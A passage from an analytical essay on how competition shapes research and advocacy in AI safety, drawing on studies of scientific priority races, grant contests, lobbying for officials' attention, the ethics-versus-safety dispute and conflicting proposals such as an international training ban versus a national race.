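Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016), in *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems*, allow for two more facts: joining a race costs something, and some researchers are more likely to win than others. They give each scientist an amount of "scientific capital", h, which covers her ability, equipment, money and contacts. If the participants have total capital H and the problem has difficulty d, they solve it after an average time of d/H, and a scientist with capital h wins with probability h/H. The winner receives a prize V. Everyone who joins pays a fixed cost F and gives up other work worth x per unit of capital per unit of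 time. A participant's expected gain is

(V − xd) × h/H − F.

In their example, three scholars consider racing to decode some prehistoric symbols. Alice has 10 units of capital, Bob has 5 and Carol has 4. The prize is 20, the difficulty is 5, other work is worth 1 and the fixed cost is 4. If Alice and Bob join, Alice can expect to gain 6 and Bob 1. Carol stays out because she would lose about 0.8 if she joined them. A race between Alice and Carol would also be stable, but Bergstrom and colleagues think it less likely because Carol would lose more by joining mistakenly than Bob would.

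Bob's entry cuts the average wait for the answer from a half to a third of a unit of time. Alice and Bob together give up no more of their other work than Alice would alone, because they finish proportionately sooner. His entry therefore adds only his fixed cost of 4, which may be worthwhile if everyone else needs the answer urgently but is wasted if they can wait.

Bergstrom and colleagues also found that letting researchers publish partial results can delay the full solution. Some researchers may take credit for the easy stages and then drop out, though they would have worked to the end if they could publish only a complete answer.

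### What scientists lose by coming second

Priority races are hard to study, because the losers often abandon their projects without publishing. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, got around this problem by studying structural biology, in which scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Journals require them to upload each structure to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, before publication. The archive hides the structure from rivals for some months, usually until the paper appears.

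Hill and Stein looked for races in which separate teams uploaded the same structure before any could see a rival's, and the team whose structure became public first won. They found 1,611 between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5 per cent of all projects.

The losing papers received 21 per cent fewer citations and were nearly 20 per cent less likely to appear in one of the ten leading journals. But the race was far from winner-take-all. The losers were only 2.6 per cent less likely to publish at all, and their papers got 44 per cent of the pair's combined citations. Most of the citation gap came from publishing in a less prominent journal, and among papers in the same journal it was only 4 per cent.

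The outcome was hard to predict from the teams' reputations or experience, which makes it less likely that the losers were simply worse scientists. Reputation did affect credit, however. A well-known laboratory that beat an obscure one received 65 per cent of the citations, while an obscure laboratory that beat a well-known one received only 46 per cent. Losing also reduced citations to a team's later work by 20 per cent, and the effect was about twice as large for novices as for veterans.

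Scientists overestimate how common races are and how much harm they do. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists what would happen to a paper they had just submitted.

| | Scientists' estimate | Found in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival publishes first | 27% | 3% |
| Chance of still publishing if one does | 67% | 85% |
| Citations lost | 59% | 21% |

This supports the view that rivals rarely scoop anyone so completely that years of work become worthless. It is also consistent with an older survey in which nearly two-thirds of scientists said they had lost a race at some point, because someone who completes 35 projects, each with a 3 per cent risk of losing the race, has a 66 per cent chance of losing at least one.

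The 3 per cent covers only races that end after both teams have finished the research. Teams that lost earlier, after collecting their experimental data but before uploading a structure, took 1.4 years longer to upload than teams that lost after uploading. They often used the time to add more structures, study what the protein does and build on the winner's findings, so work that would have been a duplicate became partly new.

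In the calculation about crowding, eight groups still join if a fixed amount of credit is divided among the successful groups instead of all going to one, because each group's expected share is the same. But a second paper may earn credit without taking any from the first. If every later success earned 79 per cent as much credit as the first, a group could expect nearly 16 per cent however many others joined, and none would leave for 10 per cent elsewhere. Some journals now give scientists a grace period to submit a result after a rival has published it. This gives them less reason to rush, but it could make crowded questions more attractive.

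### Why the most important proteins get hastier work

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, then studied how competition affects the quality of research. In their model, a scientist who spends longer on a project produces better work but runs a greater risk that someone else will finish first. The model predicts that scientists will rush important projects most, because those projects attract more rivals.

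Hill and Stein tested this on about 20,000 protein structures. The Protein Data Bank contains objective measures of each structure's quality, such as how finely the experimental data show the structure and how well the proposed shape fits those data. To estimate how important each protein had looked beforehand, they predicted how often other scientists would cite the result. They based these predictions on facts known at the start, such as the organism the protein came from and how many papers already discussed it.

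Proteins at the 90th percentile of importance were 60 per cent more likely to be in a race than those at the 10th. Scientists finished work on the more important proteins more than two months sooner, and the quality of that work was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

To check whether important proteins are harder to work on, Hill and Stein allowed for the size of the molecule, which affects the difficulty. This made little difference to their results. They also compared structural-genomics groups, which governments fund to cover a wide variety of proteins, with other scientists. Hill explained in Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science* (2025) that these groups worked through lists of proteins without pressure to write many papers. They published about a fifth of their structures in journals, while other scientists published more than four-fifths.

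Structural-genomics groups and other scientists produced work of similar quality on unimportant proteins. From the least to the most important proteins, quality fell by about 0.26 standard deviations in the structural-genomics groups and 0.65 among the others. The structural-genomics groups spent slightly longer on important proteins than on unimportant ones, while the others spent less time on them.

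Hill and Stein attribute the difference of about 0.4 standard deviations to competition. They consider this estimate cautious because the structural-genomics groups may also care somewhat about publishing first. But the comparison is imperfect, since these groups chose smaller and simpler proteins on average, and scientists did not join either kind of group at random.

Hill and Stein gave 309 structural biologists imaginary projects and randomly varied how much competition they were told to expect. Those told that nobody else was likely to be doing similar work planned to spend 17 months on the project, compared with 11 months for those told that a rival almost certainly was. The second group also scored 3.4 per cent lower on an index of six planned precautions, with a larger drop for repeating key experiments. A wider survey of 8,237 researchers found similar responses in most of the ten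 fields it covered. However, fewer than one in ten of those contacted replied, and people may not do what they say they would.

Other scientists eventually repaired most of the lost quality, but improving a structure usually means growing a new crystal and repeating the experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that this has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. Rushing does much less harm when later researchers can build on the existing work. An earlier version of *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2024) gives the contrasting example of the ornithologist Charles Sibley's 1960 survey of egg-white proteins, which covered more than 700 species of bird. If he had rushed it out with half as many, someone could have added the rest without repeating his work.

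The earlier version also describes a custom that once limited races. When a team announced that it had crystallised a protein, other teams usually let that team work out the structure. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer, and scientists began to keep their projects secret.

### The effort that goes into grant proposals

Groups usually compete for grants before they compete for results. Academics in a large survey of leading American universities spent 19 per cent of their research time on grant proposals. Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, modelled how much research is lost as a result.

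In the model, each scientist has a project whose scientific value the funder cannot observe directly. The funder ranks the proposals and pays for the best ones. Strong proposals are easier to write for good projects, so the ranking helps the funder pick good projects. But when the funder supports fewer applicants, those who still compete have to write stronger proposals to win.

If reviewers ranked the proposals perfectly, the weakest winner would spend as much on her proposal as her project was worth. With the values that Gross and Bergstrom chose for illustration, their formulas imply that proposal-writing wastes 58 per cent of the value of the funded research when 45 per cent of applicants win, and 78 per cent when only 15 per cent win. These figures already allow for what scientists learn by writing proposals.

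Scientists may also want grants for promotion or prestige, which leads them to put in more effort without improving the funder's choices. If this private reward were worth a quarter as much as the best project, the waste at a 15 per cent success rate would reach 105 per cent, and science would do better without the programme. The model has not been fitted to data, so these percentages show how the loss grows but are not estimates for any real funder.

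Gross and Bergstrom suggest a partial lottery, in which the funder rejects weak proposals and then chooses among the rest at random. In their model, waste depends on how many applicants qualify for the lottery, not on how many win. A lottery in which 45 per cent qualify is therefore as efficient as a contest in which 45 per cent win, although the projects it funds are less valuable on average than those funded through a stricter contest.

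Shortening grant applications may not reduce the time researchers spend on them. When an Australian funder halved the length of its applications in 2014, researchers spent more time on them than before. Gross and Bergstrom expected something like this, because in their model the value of the grant determines how hard people compete, regardless of the application's format.

The loss in AI safety would depend on how many applicants donors turn away. If donations grow faster than the number of groups, a larger share of applicants will succeed and the loss should fall. Donors can also affect which questions groups choose. If newcomers think that only established agendas get money, as one reader of Soares's argument claimed, they will propose similar projects even when nobody is racing them to publish.

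### How far this applies to AI safety

AI safety researchers often publish their work as preprints, which have not been peer reviewed, or as posts on company websites and forums. Preprint servers do not reject a paper because a similar one appeared recently, so the penalty for coming second could be smaller than in structural biology, where second papers lost citations mostly because they missed the leading journals. But journalists and newsletter writers may mention only the first or best-known result, and nobody seems to have measured how they divide their attention.

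Later papers commonly cite the two sparse-autoencoder papers of 2023 together, so the two do not look like rivals in a winner-take-all race. Anthropic lost little by coming second, perhaps because it was much better known. One would expect this from Hill and Stein's findings on reputation, which also suggest that small groups have more reason than large ones to fear a race.

Hill and Stein say their results should apply to another field if it meets certain conditions. Researchers must be able to tell beforehand which questions are important, and agree on them. Losing the race must carry a significant penalty, and extra time must steadily improve the work. AI safety meets the first condition only in part. Its researchers disagree about which work counts as alignment, and Soares thinks that the people with the best intuitions pursue different directions. But researchers who share a funder or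 a training programme may agree much more, and so work on the same few questions.

The company papers that Delaney and colleagues counted were concentrated in two areas, but commercial motives could explain that as well as competition for credit could. One sign that credit matters would be researchers leaving a still-useful topic when attention moved elsewhere. The retreat from sparse autoencoders is not an example of this, because the DeepMind team left after disappointing results.

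A group can also get attention by opening up a neglected question and becoming the obvious authority on it. Redwood Research worked on controlling possibly harmful models when the leading companies had published nothing on the subject, and it has since attracted one of the larger grants in the field. A later section considers whether distinctive policy proposals attract attention in the same way.

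The incentive to publish for attention probably varies widely between groups. It should be strong for a small nonprofit that must apply for another grant next year, and for newcomers who need something to show an employer. Training programmes lasting a few months may add to the pressure, because they favour projects that newcomers can finish quickly. Company teams and government institutes have steadier funding, though they may want publicity for other reasons. A group also needs less attention from others when a grant officer knows it well enough to judge its unpublished work.

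Researchers in AI safety can often see what others are doing before a paper appears. The sparse-autoencoder teams were in contact, and researchers can describe early results in forum posts without claiming to have finished. Most structural biologists, by contrast, told Hill and Stein that they rarely or never circulate a paper before a journal publishes it. But AI safety has important exceptions, such as the research that MIRI and the companies have kept private.

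Early posts also have drawbacks. Bergstrom and colleagues' argument suggests that someone who gets credit for a promising first result may move on and leave the difficult part undone. But researchers can also post failures on forums, as the DeepMind team did when it described its poor results with sparse autoencoders. Such posts may keep other groups from unknowingly repeating a failed attempt.

Hasty work may be easier to correct in AI safety than in structural biology. When researchers release their code and trained models, as Nanda did with his autoencoders, another team can test the result without starting from scratch. Releasing them does not help when the original experiment used a private model, or when repeating the experiment takes more computing power than a small group can afford. A rushed result may also influence a company or an official before anyone checks it.

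Nobody appears to have measured whether AI assistance makes simultaneous results more common. It could do so by making projects easier to start. In the example of Alice, Bob and Carol, Carol joins the race if the fixed cost falls from 4 to 3. Groups that ask the same AI system for ideas may also get similar ones.

Better tools would not necessarily increase crowding, though. Suppose that AI doubled every group's chance of success, to 40 per cent on the first question and 20 per cent on the untried questions. Groups looking for credit would then stop joining the first question once four were working on it, instead of eight. The chance that two or more of them solved it would rise only from 50 to 52 per cent. If all eight stayed because they had already hired staff and bought equipment, the chance would be 89 per cent.

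Preprints and forum posts are dated, so someone could count near-identical results that appeared within a few weeks of each other and check whether they have become more frequent. Deciding which results are the same would be difficult. The Protein Data Bank groups identical proteins automatically, but AI safety has nothing comparable, and two papers on the same method may differ as much as the sparse-autoencoder papers did.

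## Competition for the attention of governments

Groups that lobby a government cannot avoid competition as easily as researchers, who can move to a less crowded question. A country has only one national government, and its officials have little time for any one subject. An advocate who met congressional staff reported that the staff had about a hundred issues on their priority lists. Even a drafted bill seldom advances far. Lumiere (2026) notes in *A Framework for Federal AI Policy* that members of the 118th Congress, which ended in January 2025, introduced more than 150 AI bills, none of which became law.

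Companies take up most of the time that officials give to meetings on AI. Of the 97 such meetings that senior European Commission officials held in 2023, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics, according to the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 post by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, cites these figures to argue that safety groups should lobby more.

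Nonprofits compete with each other more when officials reserve a few meetings for them than when officials meet whoever asks. With reserved places, an additional meeting for one nonprofit displaces a meeting with another. Without them, it usually displaces a meeting with a company.

### How one group's lobbying affects another's

One group's lobbying can take time that officials would have given to other groups. If the groups' messages conflict, officials may conclude that nobody knows the answer and discount both sides. Lobbying can also reinforce other groups' messages by interesting officials in the whole subject.

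Suppose an official spends ten hours a month on AI, with five on the risk of extinction and five on present harms such as biased hiring software. Groups concerned about extinction then start a campaign.

| | Hours on extinction | Hours on present harms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the campaign | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| After, with displacement | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| After, with discounting | 3 | 3 | 6 |
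| After, with reinforcement | 8 | 6 | 14 |

With reinforcement, present harms receive one more hour of attention, even though their share of the total falls from 50 to 43 per cent. Someone who measured only shares of hearings or speeches would mistake this increase for displacement.

Each effect should also produce other evidence. If one subject displaced another, officials would cancel hearings on the old subject or reassign its staff when they took up the new one. If officials discounted both, they would cite the groups' disagreement as a reason to wait. If attention to one risk increased interest in the other, officials who first met a group about one would later ask about the other.

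Outside events can produce the same patterns. The release of ChatGPT drew attention to many AI risks at once, which looks like reinforcement, and a new government may lose interest in all of them, which looks like discounting. Without a comparison between officials a group had lobbied and similar officials it had not, the evidence is indirect.

### The charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harms

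The best-studied case is a dispute between AI ethics researchers and AI safety researchers. Ethics researchers mostly study harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and intrusive data collection. Safety researchers concentrate on what more capable systems might do, including causing human extinction. Some people on the ethics side say talk of extinction takes attention away from present harms.

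Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* made this charge in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. It became much more prominent in 2023, after leading AI scientists and executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That June, an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday. In October, Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, said that minimising existing harms in favour of hypothetical ones diverts resources and legislators' attention.

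The philosopher Huw Price replied to *Nature* in *Big bang, low bar* (2024), arguing that governments need to deal with both kinds of risk and that limited time was a reason to consider them together. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*, written from the safety side, said the quarrel helped companies that want no regulation. It pointed out that both communities had supported the European Union's AI Act and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

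### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether such narratives distract the public. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines with opening paragraphs about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the sets would differ in content but not in style.

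Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table shows how reading about existential risks changed the ratings.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Clear after adjustment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
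| AI can cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Immediate harm is likely | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Immediate harm would matter | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | Borderline |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The adjustment accounts for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so three or four would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by luck even if none were true.

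Headlines about extinction made people take extinction more seriously without reliably making them less worried about present harms. Only the second study found evidence of such a distraction, a fall of 0.42 points, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. The third study's p-value (0.45) implies a 95 per cent range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points, which is consistent with a small distraction but not with one as large as the second study suggested.

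However, participants in these experiments could rate both risks highly, whereas a minister has limited time to divide between them. Participants also answered after reading five headlines, while officials hear arguments for years from people whose job is to persuade them. The post *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* therefore goes too far in taking the experiments to show that the distraction claim is untrue. In the University of Zurich's summary, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of present ones.

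Public opinion is still relevant because politicians would have less reason to deal with bias and job losses if stories about extinction made voters indifferent to them. The experiments make that effect on voters unlikely, but they do not show how officials divide their time. Researchers could run similar experiments on officials, whom they have surveyed before. *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, for example, draws on surveys from 2022 and 2023.

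### What governments did after 2023

Biden's executive order followed months of headlines about extinction, but it also covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills that year on deepfakes, privacy and workers' rights. Donors also kept funding work on present harms. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, up from a 2021 grant of $0.57 million over five years.

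The charge applies better to Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Three of its four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle bias and misinformation.

In 2025 governments lost interest in both kinds of risk. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, notes that the G7 leaders' statement on AI that year did not contain the word "safety". Kraus attributes the wider retreat to the Trump administration, competition with China, pressure from industry and AI's commercial success, and not to lobbying about extinction. Displacement could still look like the cause in Britain, where the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias.

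Kraus also writes that some Republicans regard "AI safety" as a euphemism for left-wing social policy, because people have used the term for work on misinformation and diversity. In April 2025 Senator Ted Cruz accused an AI policy nonprofit of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" in line with censorship under Biden. Kraus suggests that the administration may therefore distrust all talk of AI risk, which is close to discounting. If so, groups can damage each other's standing by sharing a label, even if they don't contradict each other.

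Extinction was rarely mentioned when the United Nations consulted on AI governance in 2026, so it can hardly have crowded out many other issues there. CeSIA searched the 1,534 written submissions for exact words and found "cyber" in 518, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. Such searches miss paraphrases, but a reader estimated that about 7 per cent of submissions raised some concern about losing control of AI. Fewer than 1 per cent discussed that loss of control in terms of extinction or the permanent loss of human power.

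Interest in one risk also may not spread easily to others. According to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, Anthropic's Mythos model made ministers' advisers more willing to discuss hacking in 2026, but mostly didn't make them more interested in other risks. This is one lobbyist's experience, though he had good reason to hope their interest would spread.

### How ethics and safety papers treat each other

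The AI ethics and AI safety communities quarrel much less in their research than in the press. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 papers on AI safety. An AI model, GPT-6 Luna, scored each paper from 1 to 4 on "engagement" (how directly the paper discusses the other field's positions) and "integration" (how far it combines the two fields' concerns). Scores of 3 and 4 count as high.

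| | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Confrontation | High | Low | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Coexistence | Low | High | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Bridging | High | High | 1.2% | 2.1% |

Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field, but only 32 papers in the whole collection did. Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60 per cent of the safety papers never referred to the other field.

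Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but a low score does not show that anyone refused. Someone writing about bias in face recognition, for example, has no particular reason to discuss superintelligence.

The scores are also uncertain. The researchers checked all 172 papers that the model first put in one of the three rare categories, but only 100 of those it classified as disengaged. One engaged paper missed in that sample would suggest about 34 missed in the whole collection. The researchers' ratings initially agreed only moderately with the model's. Agreement improved after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their own ratings, so the later figure is not independent confirmation.

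These papers contain few open contradictions, so officials who read them are less likely to discount them than the public quarrel suggests. The two fields also share concerns about weak governance, poor transparency about data and unreliable benchmarks. But the papers do not record what researchers tell legislators, and the few who confront the other field may testify most.

### Green-Lowe's case for more advocates

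Groups can also miss out on governments' attention because they do not ask for it. Jason Green-Lowe, executive director of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), argued in 2025 that the field produced far more ideas than it promoted. He had a stake in the argument because CAIP lobbied Congress directly and the usual donors had declined to fund it. He warned that it would close unless it found money within 30 days.

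Using websites and LinkedIn profiles, Green-Lowe estimated that the United States had 202.5 full-time equivalents in AI governance research and 55.75 in advocacy, a ratio of 3.6 to one. He left out CAIP's own ten staff because he expected them to lose their jobs. Counting them all as advocates would lower the ratio to about 3.1. He also allowed for researchers who spend a tenth of their time on advocacy, at half the effectiveness of a professional, and still got almost three to one. He did not publish his list, partly because some groups prefer a low profile, so outsiders cannot easily check how he classified people.

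He treats the value of the field's work as the quality of its ideas multiplied by the power of the advocacy behind them. If each grew in proportion to the number of people working on it, an even split would be best, and dividing his 258 people evenly would raise the product by 48 per cent. If extra researchers improved the ideas less and less while extra advocates stayed equally useful, the best split would have more advocates than researchers, which is what he recommends. A harmful idea has negative quality in this formula, so more advocacy for it makes the outcome worse.

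Green-Lowe listed eleven "orphaned" proposals that, as far as he knew, nobody had worked out in enough detail and taken to the people who could adopt them. They included compulsory insurance for AI developers, monitoring of large clusters of AI chips, an international crisis hotline, and a waiver that would let companies discuss safety standards without fear of antitrust prosecution.

He thought officials wanted one drafted bill, because they had no time to compare options and fill in the details. A paper might say that the government could require owners of advanced chips to register the chips' location. He would prefer it to say that the Department of Energy should hire three people to collect and analyse annual reports on where particular chips are. When CAIP showed officials its own model bill, they often asked which department would run the new office, which led CAIP's staff to discover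 that the standards agency they might have chosen did not want to enforce anything. Another advocate found that congressional staff kept asking for draft legislation.

A draft bill can attract attention even without powerful sponsors. In June 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan circulated a draft of the Great American AI Act. LawAI, a legal think tank, remarked on how much attention it received even though its sponsors were fairly junior and seemed to lack their leaders' backing. LawAI thought the bill deserved the attention because it considered it the best attempt so far at a federal framework. But the bill had to compete with other AI policy news. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) records that, in the same week, the White House issued an executive order on AI and OpenAI published its own complete framework.

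### Replies to Green-Lowe

One reader replied that there should be many more ideas than drafted bills, because a few policies probably account for most of the possible benefit, while others turn out to be impractical or harmful. After a quick look through the list, and without claiming expertise, he judged only three of the eleven policies clearly good and important. He doubted, for example, that easier visas for AI researchers would be worth the risk of espionage.

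Green-Lowe agreed that the field could reasonably propose five or ten times as many ideas as it drafted. But he argued that it shouldn't spend five or ten times as much time proposing ideas as drafting them, because having an idea should be quick and drafting is slow. This is a good answer if the hard part is the wording, but a weaker one if it takes months of research to find out whether a proposal would do harm, as the visa example suggests.

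A detailed draft also gives critics more to attack. One critic complained that CAIP's model bill was too prescriptive to keep up with the technology. Green-Lowe replied that the new office could revise all of the bill's technical definitions.

Other readers worried about the effect on later lobbying. One thought that Republicans had turned against AI safety because advocates worked with the Biden administration. If so, the groups that won the government's attention in 2023 made it harder for others to win it in 2025. Green-Lowe considered Republican opposition real but weak, and said advocates should insist on sponsors from both parties.

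### Why repeating the same request can help

Duplication may be more useful in lobbying than in research. A second laboratory that publishes the same finding usually gets less credit, but *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* argues that officials rarely change their minds until they have heard the same message from several independent people. It cites research in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, and infers that a single meeting with a busy adviser achieves almost nothing. It recommends that funders stop treating a second group with the same message as redundant.

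He runs a group that would gain from such funding. A conversation with a voter is also quite different from a meeting with a minister's adviser. The argument also depends on the messengers being independent. If an official learns that five groups share a donor and read the same reports, she may count them as one. Five meetings also take five times as much of her time as one, which may leave less for a group with something new to say.

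### Adapting the case to the government of the day

When officials lose interest in safety, groups can present their proposals as serving other goals. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Tech Brew's *Governments are backing off AI safety concerns* reported how several groups responded. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety presented export controls on chips and support for American chip factories as serving both safety and innovation. The head of the AI Policy Institute spoke of gaining a strategic advantage over China as well as preventing catastrophe. The Responsible AI Institute instead moved away from policy advocacy to build tools for its corporate members.

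In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recommends a broader strategy of making better arguments for safety, proposing policies that also serve the government's existing aims, and preparing plans for when interest returns. For example, a government that cares about economic growth might support the use of AI in vaccine development, which could also protect people against engineered pathogens. She insists that the benefit beyond safety must be genuine.

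Campaigners have similar reasons to adapt their message to the public. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argued that concern rises when campaigns discuss jobs, relationships and mental health. They also argued that campaigns about extinction had not produced lasting public action. Safety groups that follow this advice will talk more about present harms, which could bring them closer to ethics groups or make the two compete over the same subject.

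Groups can adapt their message so far that officials never hear about the risk. The head of CeSIA describes a joint submission that about ten organisations made to an international consultation. Most of them had signed a call for "red lines" on AI, but the submission named no specific risk because they wanted to avoid putting officials off. CeSIA refused to sign and sent its own submission. CeSIA had itself taken the page about risks off its website to look more institutional, which its head now considers a mistake. He argues that officials who adopt a recommendation without understanding the reason for it will not defend it once it becomes inconvenient.

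An argument tailored to one government can also be awkward under the next. A group that has spent two years promoting AI safety as a way to beat China may struggle to argue for an agreement with China. Groups that kept explaining their original concern can more easily follow Whittlestone's advice to prepare for renewed interest, because officials already know what those groups want and why.

### Competition between AI, pandemics and nuclear war

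Groups that work on different existential risks may compete for the attention of the same officials, especially those responsible for national security. Some critics said in 2023 that making extinction from AI a global priority would distract from pandemics and nuclear war. There is much less evidence on this than on competition between AI ethics and AI safety. Hoes and Gilardi compared existential AI risks with immediate ones, so their study does not settle the question.

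Price's rule for deciding which risks deserve attention is that the worse a possible disaster, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He notes that NASA's managers aimed to keep the chance of losing a space shuttle to 1 in 100,000, while commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights. Since AI might threaten everyone, he suggests the aviation figure as a very rough upper limit on acceptable risk. An official can use this rule to identify risks she must not ignore, but if AI, pandemics and nuclear war all qualify, she still has to decide how to divide her time among them.

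That division depends on marginal value as well as the size of each risk. Suppose the first hour a minister spends on AI is worth ten times as much as the first hour on pandemics, and that the value of another hour on AI halves with every five hours she spends on it. After 20 hours, another hour on AI is worth about 0.6 times as much as a first hour on pandemics, so she should switch to pandemics, but a group that works only on AI has little reason to tell her this.

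Some measures serve more than one cause. Rules requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA would make it harder to build a dangerous pathogen, with or without AI. Specialists had long advocated such screening, and the Trump administration mentioned it in its AI Action Plan, so interest in AI gave a pandemic measure another way to reach officials. By mid-2026, however, screening was still not compulsory. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to limit AI's role in nuclear decisions, which concerns both AI and nuclear risk.

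A more ambitious proposal is for groups to ask governments for one policy covering all catastrophic hazards. A single office could assess the risks together and plan for consequences that many disasters share, such as overwhelmed hospitals, failed power grids and food shortages. Officials would hear one request instead of several rival ones. They could accept it without deciding whether AI is more dangerous than a pandemic, and the policy might survive if a new government lost interest in any one risk. Whittlestone's case for crisis preparedness has some of the same appeal, since a government may want to prepare for an attack on its infrastructure whatever it thinks about extinction.

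The proposal works better for responding to disasters than for preventing them. Food reserves could help people survive either a nuclear war or a severe pandemic, and might keep a catastrophe from causing human extinction. They would do little against an AI system that humans could no longer control. Each disaster takes different measures to prevent, such as DNA screening for pandemics, arms control for nuclear war and rules for developers of advanced AI. A general office would have to obtain these measures from separate ministries and still choose which to press for first.

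A broad policy could also allow a government to list every hazard without acting on any, much as the ten organisations discussed unacceptable risks without naming one. Groups could guard against this by asking for a named department, a budget and specific duties for each hazard. But the more they specify, the more they have to agree on which hazards come first, and they would then compete over the drafting of the bill, when the single request was meant to avoid such rivalry.

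## When proposed solutions are incompatible

Groups that agree on which hazard to address first may still ask a government to do opposite things about it. However, many proposals that people describe as rivals differ but are compatible. Three tests help to identify which proposals actually conflict.

- Coexistence: can both proposals be in force at once?
- Interference: if both are in force, does one reduce the effect of the other?
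- Opportunity: do both need the same bill, treaty or political moment?

Two proposals are compatible if their only conflict is that they need the same opportunity. A government can adopt one now and the other later if another opportunity comes.

Many pairs of proposals pass all three tests. Green-Lowe's list of orphaned policies, for example, included compulsory insurance for AI developers and an international crisis hotline. A government could adopt both, and neither would make the other less effective. Insurance would require an act of Congress, and a hotline an agreement with another country. Their supporters may still compete for an official's time.

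Even proposals that need the same bill can often share it. The draft Great American AI Act, for instance, combined rules for AI companies with penalties for fraud, job forecasts and a study of liquid cooling for data centres. The main drawback was its size. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the sponsors split it up because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees.

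### An international halt and a national lead

MIRI published a draft treaty in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues). Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training new models with more than 10^24 operations. The coalition would monitor smaller training runs and forbid research that advances towards superintelligence. Because its members would not trust each other, they would track AI chips and verify how the owners used them. People could keep using existing AI systems. Scher and colleagues thought the agreement would be sufficient if states adopted it immediately, but accepted that the political will did not yet exist.

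The much shorter *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. It does not set a limit on training or explain how to enforce the ban.

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the United States and its allies had to stay ahead of China in developing superintelligence, because he expected it to give its first owner a decisive military advantage. He also regarded the lead as a safety measure, since a country that is a year or two ahead can stop for some months to work on alignment, while one that is only a month or two ahead probably cannot.

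A country cannot obey MIRI's limit and also race to train ever larger models, so these two proposals are incompatible. The *Statement on Superintelligence* is less restrictive, because a government could support it and still try to lead in medical or industrial AI. But that government could not also follow Aschenbrenner's plan to reach superintelligence first.

The two sides could still use some of the same measures. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe a push in Congress to add limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill. One proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, along with remote access to them. Knowing where the chips are helps a government enforce an export ban, and would also help it enforce a treaty. But a permanent ban meant to hold China back could make China less willing to sign a treaty.

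The supporters of each plan also disagree about when to seek a deal. Aschenbrenner wanted to offer China one once the American lead was beyond doubt. MIRI wants the agreement first because it thinks the race may end in catastrophe before anyone offers a deal.

### Threatened sabotage and a joint laboratory

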